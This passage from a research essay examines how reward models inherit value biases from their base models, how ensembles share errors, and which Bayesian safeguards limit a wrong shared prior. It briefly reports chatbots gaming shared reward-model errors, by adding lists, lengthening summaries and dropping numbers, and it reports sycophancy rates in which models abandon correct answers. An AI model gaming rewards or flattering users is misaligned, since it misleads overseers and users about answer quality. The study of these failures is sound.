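If reward models inherit this difference from their base models, it should exist before reward training. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same pattern as in the reward models. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so instruction tuning did not create it.

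They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model $\pi_1$. The best policy $\pi_2$ under this objective satisfies

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp(\beta\,r(x,y))$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Taking logarithms shows that $\log\pi_2(y\mid x)-\log\pi_1(y\mid x)$ equals the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. One can therefore ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

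The raw difference has a practical flaw. A nonsense token with probability $10^{-12}$ under one model and $10^{-9}$ under the other gets a score of 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

The nonsense token now scores almost zero, while a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

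For the question about the greatest thing ever, the token with the highest score for turning Gemma into Llama was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark, and the second lowest was "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. The difference between the public reward models is therefore unlikely to have been only an effect of size.

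### How much preference data it takes

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, and used the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair of models on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. For these models, they did search the full vocabulary, every 1,000 training steps.

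In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few thousand steps as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining between the models. Training went through the data twice, so the second pass did little to bring the models closer together.

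New comparisons helped more. The final gap was smaller in runs with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference.

That is a lot of data to outweigh a prior, but most comparisons of chatbot answers probably reveal little about love or freedom, just as errands in rooms without a fireplace revealed nothing about fires. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something similar for the positions that language models take on topics such as immigration. Training on standard preference data usually shifted these positions only modestly, because the chosen and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, the same kind of training could change the positions substantially. They studied chatbots, but reward models learn from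 the same kind of pairs.

The threshold of 100,000 comparisons isn't general. Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and the other two models did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. It remained after 106,000 comparisons.

The other exception is a pair of public models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a regulariser, a penalty that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Like the penalty of Gleave and Habryka, it may keep the models' parameters near the prior however much data they are trained on. We can't tell how much of the difference it explains without a run on the same data without the regulariser.

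The training method may also have preserved some of the gap in the controlled runs. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It is unclear whether training every parameter would override the base model sooner.

### What the word scores leave open

A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" as a one-word answer may still judge two paragraphs of advice sensibly, and chatbots rarely answer in one word. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which are still much shorter than a normal reply. The controlled runs tracked only agency and communion, for one prompt, in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Other values could fade sooner or persist longer.

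The experiments don't show that either Llama or Gemma is the wrong starting point. That would require knowing how the people who supplied the comparisons would rank the same words, which the experiments didn't measure. The two reward models disagree because the comparisons determine only part of the reward, and the base model determines the rest.

### Other traits that follow the base model

Concurrent work found the same persistence in chatbots. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a politeness test in which a friend has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the model chooses what to tell them from eight phrases such as "not amazing". They assumed the model chooses by a softmax rule over a weighted sum of three aims: to inform, to be kind, and to appear a certain way to the listener.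 They then inferred the weights from the choices, which is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning.

They trained Qwen and Llama models on each of two feedback datasets with each of two algorithms, eight combinations in all. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The dataset had a visible effect, but in every combination Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and the overall profiles did not converge. Under one algorithm, however, the balance between honesty and kindness that the models tried to project ended up at about the same value for all four combinations of model and dataset.

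*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested the role of pretraining by swapping the instruction data of different language models. After the swap, models with the same pretraining had more similar cognitive biases than models with the same instruction data.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, seems to have a different origin. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never give up a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion. In one model whose developers released every training stage, the rate of giving up correct answers this way rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

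*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison for reward models, because three of the models tested came from the same training pipeline, Skywork V2. The first column of figures shows how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The second shows the correlation between the stated confidence that the model rewarded and the correctness of the answer, where 1 is perfect.

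| Training pipeline and base model | Endorsed the wrong answer | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 0.18 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 0.27 |

Changing the base model from Llama to Qwen changed the sycophancy rate by 7 points, while changing the pipeline on the same Llama model changed it by 27. For confidence, the base model made the larger difference. The table covers too few models to establish a rule, but it suggests that the base model's influence varies by trait.

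The base model contributes skills as well as biases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times as large. It also reports that reinforcement learning worked much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different starting models. Developers thus have a practical reason to build both from the same one, but then any bias in the base model can influence the result twice, first through the chatbot's initial behaviour and then through the reward that is supposed to correct it.

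### When several reward models make the same mistake

A developer can train several reward models and average their scores, but as with the source homes, averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained a language model, T5, five times with different random seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again with different seeds, and repeated the procedure at three model sizes.

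The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several new answers. Reward models from the same pretraining run as that one also tended to overrate the chosen answer, while those from other runs scored it considerably lower. All the runs used the same architecture and source of text, so a different seed was enough to change which mistakes the reward models made.

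Averaging across pretraining runs therefore worked better than averaging across fine-tuning runs. In one test on summarizing Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

Even the more varied group shared some errors. After a chatbot was trained with reinforcement learning on the group's average score, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the group rewarded these changes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that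 comparing the members' scores can't reveal errors they all share.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question on one leaderboard wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models with the same provider or architecture, but also between more accurate models from different providers.

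Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlations between language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But judges from the same model family had more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, and slightly less similar errors on another.

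In the main group of ten judges, the average correlation was 0.21. By the calculation used for the source homes, those ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Some of that last correlation may come from wrong reference labels, since every judge that answers a mislabeled question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on 4% of the questions. The judges would then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even without any shared bias. Hossain and colleagues found that added label noise hardly changed the correlation among the ten open-weight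 judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of the questions, so a few bad labels mattered much less.

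## Limiting the influence of a wrong shared prior

Medical statisticians face a problem much like the manufacturer's. Earlier trials show how patients on a placebo tend to fare, so a new trial that uses those results can recruit fewer patients, but its patients may respond differently from the earlier ones. The statisticians' safeguards include mixture priors, opt-out models and conflict checks. In theory these also work for rewards, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on reward inference, so the support for them comes from clinical trials and from arithmetic like that for the rug.

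### A broad component in the prior

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, mix the prior learned from earlier trials with a very broad one. For the rug weight, the mixture is

$$p(\theta)=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2)+\rho\,\mathcal N(\mu,v)$$

where $v$ is much larger than $\tau^2$, and $\rho$ is the probability, before any demonstration, that the other homes are a poor guide to this one. After $n$ demonstrations with average $\bar y$, the weight on the broad component becomes

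$$\rho'=\frac{\rho\,\mathcal N(\bar y;\,\mu,\,v+\sigma^2/n)}{\rho\,\mathcal N(\bar y;\,\mu,\,v+\sigma^2/n)+(1-\rho)\,\mathcal N(\bar y;\,\mu,\,\tau^2+\sigma^2/n)}$$

Each density measures how well one component predicted the readings. The robot averages the partial-pooling estimates under the two components, with weights $\rho'$ and $1-\rho'$. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the components as competing models, one that uses historical data and one that does not.

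Suppose the source homes give a centre of −5 and a variance of 1, the broad component has a variance of 100 and a weight of 0.1, and the noise variance is 4 as before. The new owner's readings average −10.

| Demonstrations | Weight on the broad component | Estimate | Estimate without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −6.79 | −6.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −9.65 | −7.50 |
| 16 | 0.996 | −9.98 | −9.00 |

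After one demonstration, the robot still relies mostly on the shared prior, because a single reading of −10 could be noise. After 16, it hardly relies on the prior. The safeguard is therefore weakest when demonstrations are scarce, which is when the prior has the most influence.

The same difficulty could have arisen in a real trial. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) discusses a test of the drug secukinumab with only six placebo patients, for which eight earlier trials had supplied a prior centred on a response rate of 26%. One of the six patients responded, as expected, but the paper considers what would have happened if four had. The original prior would have given an estimate of 31%. If a uniform distribution has a tenth of the prior weight, the formula raises this only to about 39%, because four responders in six are only about three times as probable under the uniform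 distribution as under the original prior.

The safeguard has little effect when the prior's error is smaller. The faulty sensor put the centre at −2 when the true weight was −5. Adding a broad component around the same centre moves the estimate only from −2.6 to −2.7 after one demonstration, and from −4.4 to −4.6 after 16.

Limiting the prior's influence increases error only modestly if the prior is right. For typical owners, the expected squared error after one demonstration rises from 0.80 to about 0.93, still far below the 4 expected without sharing. Clinical trials have stricter requirements. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites a warning that a trial designed to control its false-positive rate even when the old data are misleading may gain no statistical power from them, and may lose some.

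Someone also has to choose $\rho$. In principle $\rho$ expresses a belief, but *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that in practice statisticians often pick a value that gives acceptable error rates.

### Features that nobody demonstrates

The broad component can also restore the robot's caution about the open fire. The owner never demonstrates anything near a fire, so the estimate stays at −2 and the weight on the broad component stays at 0.1. But if the robot plans for the worst of a hundred samples, that sample is now typically about −17, compared with −4.5 under the narrow prior alone. The robot keeps well away from the fire, as the true weight of −5 requires, but it would also keep away from untested things that are harmless.

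This works only if each feature has its own broad component. If a single weight covers the whole reward, evidence that the prior is right about rugs also counts as evidence that it is right about fires. A thousand errands that confirm the prior about rugs then reduce that weight from 0.1 to about 0.01, and the worst of a hundred samples for the fire returns to about −4.8.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses no prior and guards against the worst reward consistent with the feedback. This protects the robot from mistakes in other homes, but it also prevents the robot from learning anything from those homes.

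### Letting any task opt out

A mixture limits the source homes' influence on the new home, but one odd source home can still distort the prior for every home. Suppose the manufacturer knows the weights of twenty homes almost exactly. Nineteen scatter around −5 with variance 1, and one is at −15. The odd home moves the centre only to −5.5, but it raises the estimated variance from 1 to about 6. After one demonstration in a new home, the own-data weight rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and a typical owner's expected squared error doubles to about 1.6.

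In 2016, Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a model for this problem in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several types of cancer at once. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) describes the model. In the rug example, each home's weight comes from the shared distribution $\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2)$ with some probability, and otherwise from a separate distribution for that home alone. The data update this probability for every home. The weight of the home at −15 would almost certainly be assigned to its separate distribution, so it would barely affect the centre and variance for the others.

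A home that keeps sharing is still pulled towards the common centre, and *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that this can increase errors when the groups differ. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds the option of partial sharing and models a drug's toxicity and benefits separately. Similarly, a robot could share what it knows about rugs between homes but not what it knows about noise.

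Opting out only handles isolated errors. If all twenty homes had the faulty sensor, their weights would agree, so none of them would opt out. The new home, with its working sensor, would look like the exception and would need several good demonstrations to overcome the shared prior.

The Dirichlet process can already keep a home out of the existing groups by starting a new one for it. But Choi and Kim tested it only with reliable source data, so their results do not show how well it works when the prior is wrong.

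### Checking whether the prior and the data conflict

The robot can also test the prior before relying on it. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compute how surprising the data are under the prior's own predictions. For normal readings, the probability of an average at least as far from the centre as the observed one is

$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{|\bar y-\mu|}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right)\right]$$

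where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small value indicates a conflict. The table applies this to the unusual owner above and to the two bad priors from the source homes, which were both centred on −2.

| Demonstrations | Owner at −10, sound prior | Faulty sensor, variance 1 | Installers, variance 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| 16 | below 0.0001 | 0.007 | below 0.0001 |

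With the usual threshold of 0.05, one demonstration is not enough to detect either bad prior, but four are enough to detect both. The installers' prior is easier to detect because it is narrower.

More data do not always help the check detect a wrong prior. Evans and Jang (2011) proved in *A limit result for the prior predictive* that the check converges to a measure of how surprising the true value is under the prior. If the prior's centre is wrong by one standard deviation, the limit is 0.32, so the check will usually miss the error however long the robot watches. An error of that size does little harm when the robot has many informative demonstrations, but it matters in the next home, where the robot has few.

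A conflict in one home also doesn't show whether the prior is wrong or the owner is unusual. A manufacturer can tell which by checking many new homes together. If twenty new homes with working sensors supply one demonstration each, their average should lie within about 0.5 of the prior's centre if the prior is correct, but the faulty prior is off by 3. No single robot could have detected that error from one demonstration. Bayarri and Castellanos's *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* compares several methods for checking the shared level of such a model.

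The check would also have worked for the owner of the antique rug, because the owner's detour was very improbable under the model with only two possible penalties.

Evans and Moshonov insist on checking the model of the data before testing the prior against the data. For a robot, that model includes the rule for how people choose. If the rule is wrong in the same way in every home, the prior and the new readings agree, and the test finds no conflict. Evans and Moshonov leave open what to do when there is a conflict. A robot could ask the owner, collect more demonstrations, or fall back on a broader prior.

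### Testing the prior on whole tasks

To test the shared prior, the manufacturer has to leave out entire source homes, learn the prior from the rest, and see how well it predicts the demonstrations from the homes left out. Holding back some demonstrations from each home only tests how well the robot has learned those homes.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ran such a test on seven datasets of people choosing between cars, trips, beers or credit cards. Their model gives each person weights on attributes such as price and travel time and assumes softmax choices, so it infers rewards in the sense used here. They left out 100 people from each dataset, fitted a hierarchical model to the rest, and used the resulting population prior to predict the left-out people's choices before observing any of them. Its accuracy was 11 to 50 percentage points higher than that of an uninformed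 prior. The largest gains overstate the population prior's benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on two datasets.

They also tried a prior built from a language model's estimates, such as how much a traveller with a given description would pay to save an hour. On a survey of Chinese car buyers, this prior predicted 43.6% of choices correctly, compared with 36.3% for the uninformed prior. But its *log-loss*, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was worse, at 1.150 against 1.100. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this overconfidence. Population priors fitted to fewer than about six of these buyers had even worse log-loss.

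Most of the extra work is computing, since each round of testing requires learning the prior again. The test is most likely to miss an error that the left-out homes share with the rest. If every home has the faulty sensor, a prior with the same fault predicts the left-out homes well. Leaving out all the homes with one sensor type, or all those where a particular installer gave the demonstrations, reveals more. Arcanjo and colleagues had data from a nearly identical car survey in the United States. They fitted a separate prior for each country, but one could instead learn the prior in one country and test it in the other.

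One can also measure a safeguard directly by damaging the prior on purpose. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which studies how to choose a language model for each incoming request, tests priors of five quality levels, the worst of which is inverted. A manufacturer of household robots could reverse one weight in the source data and count the demonstrations needed to recover.

### Letting the data decide how much to pool

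Gleave and Habryka set the strength of their pooling penalty by hand. Estimating $\tau^2$ from the source homes avoids that choice, but it gives a wrong prior more influence when the sources agree because they share an error, as the installers did.

Some clinical methods use the new data to set how much the old data counts. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes the *elastic prior*, which widens as the old and new data diverge, and the *self-adapting mixture*, which sets the weight on the old data by comparing the difference between the two datasets with a difference doctors would consider important.

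A simple version for the rug would increase $\tau^2$ until the gap between the reading and the centre is no larger than the prior's typical prediction error. After one reading of −10, the estimate is −9.2, much closer to the reading than the fixed mixture's −6.8. With the faulty sensor, it is −3.7 instead of −2.7. But the rule also reacts to noise, so for typical owners the expected squared error rises from 0.80 to 1.87, twice their error under the mixture. The robot can't tell from one reading whether the prior or the reading is wrong, so a rule that reacts faster to bad priors also makes less use of good ones.

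Even the adaptive methods can borrow too heavily despite a conflict. *WOW* (2025) gives an example and notes that several of these methods depend on a threshold set by the user.

Arcanjo and colleagues' results favour learning the prior's whole covariance, which describes how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. When they replaced the fixed covariance around the language model's guesses with one learned from other people, the system learned faster from a new person's choices on six of the seven datasets. Asking the language model for a plausible range did not work as well. On their development dataset, they had to widen its ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned as quickly as it did with a fixed-width prior.

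### Asking about what only the prior has settled

All these methods need evidence about the weight in question, which the owner may never provide unless asked. The robot can compute the own-data weight for each feature and look for features where it is near zero and a mistake would be serious. The fire is an obvious candidate, and the robot could ask about it without driving near one by having the owner compare two recordings.

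*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is the closest test on reward inference. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In simulation, this generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features.

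Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed its current behaviour. The researchers told the robot which feature to name, so the study tested whether naming the neglected feature helps, not whether the robot can identify it.

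The method could overlook the fire in two ways. First, a language model decides which features are relevant and might discard this one, and the robot never asks about discarded features. Second, if no room has a fireplace, nothing about fires varies between demonstrations, which the method would probably mistake for careful attention by the demonstrator. Merker and colleagues did not use a prior learned from other tasks, so their results don't show how well asking questions corrects such a prior.

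A wrong learned prior can even keep a system from asking the questions that would correct it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns how preferences about a chatbot's answers correlate across a population, then asks each new user the questions that should reveal the most. On simulated users, five questions achieved 80.8% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the person, while using the population's averages and asking nothing achieved about 75%. If the population data wrongly make a preference look settled, a question about it seems uninformative and the system is unlikely to ask it. The paper warns of bias from population data and recommends letting users correct what the system infers.

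*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses a related problem: when the model is wrong, the questions that look most informative may reveal much less than expected. Its method chooses questions by their worst-case value across models within a limited distance of the assumed one.

A simpler remedy is for the robot to ignore the shared prior when deciding what to ask. Villin and colleagues measure information only from the current expert's demonstrations, so an environment that exercises an untested feature keeps a high priority even if other homes might have made the robot confident about that feature. The drawback is that the robot asks some questions about things it already had right.

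Another possibility is to ask an expert which source tasks the new one resembles. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* proves that this reduces negative transfer if, among other conditions, the error in placing the new task is smaller than the difference between the source tasks and the new one.

A single answer may not be enough. Four demonstrations near a fire move the estimate only from −2 to −3.5, or to −3.7 with a broad component. The robot needs more answers or more precise ones, such as comparisons between routes that differ only in how close they pass to the fire. It also needs a feature for fires, because it can't choose to ask about a feature it doesn't have.
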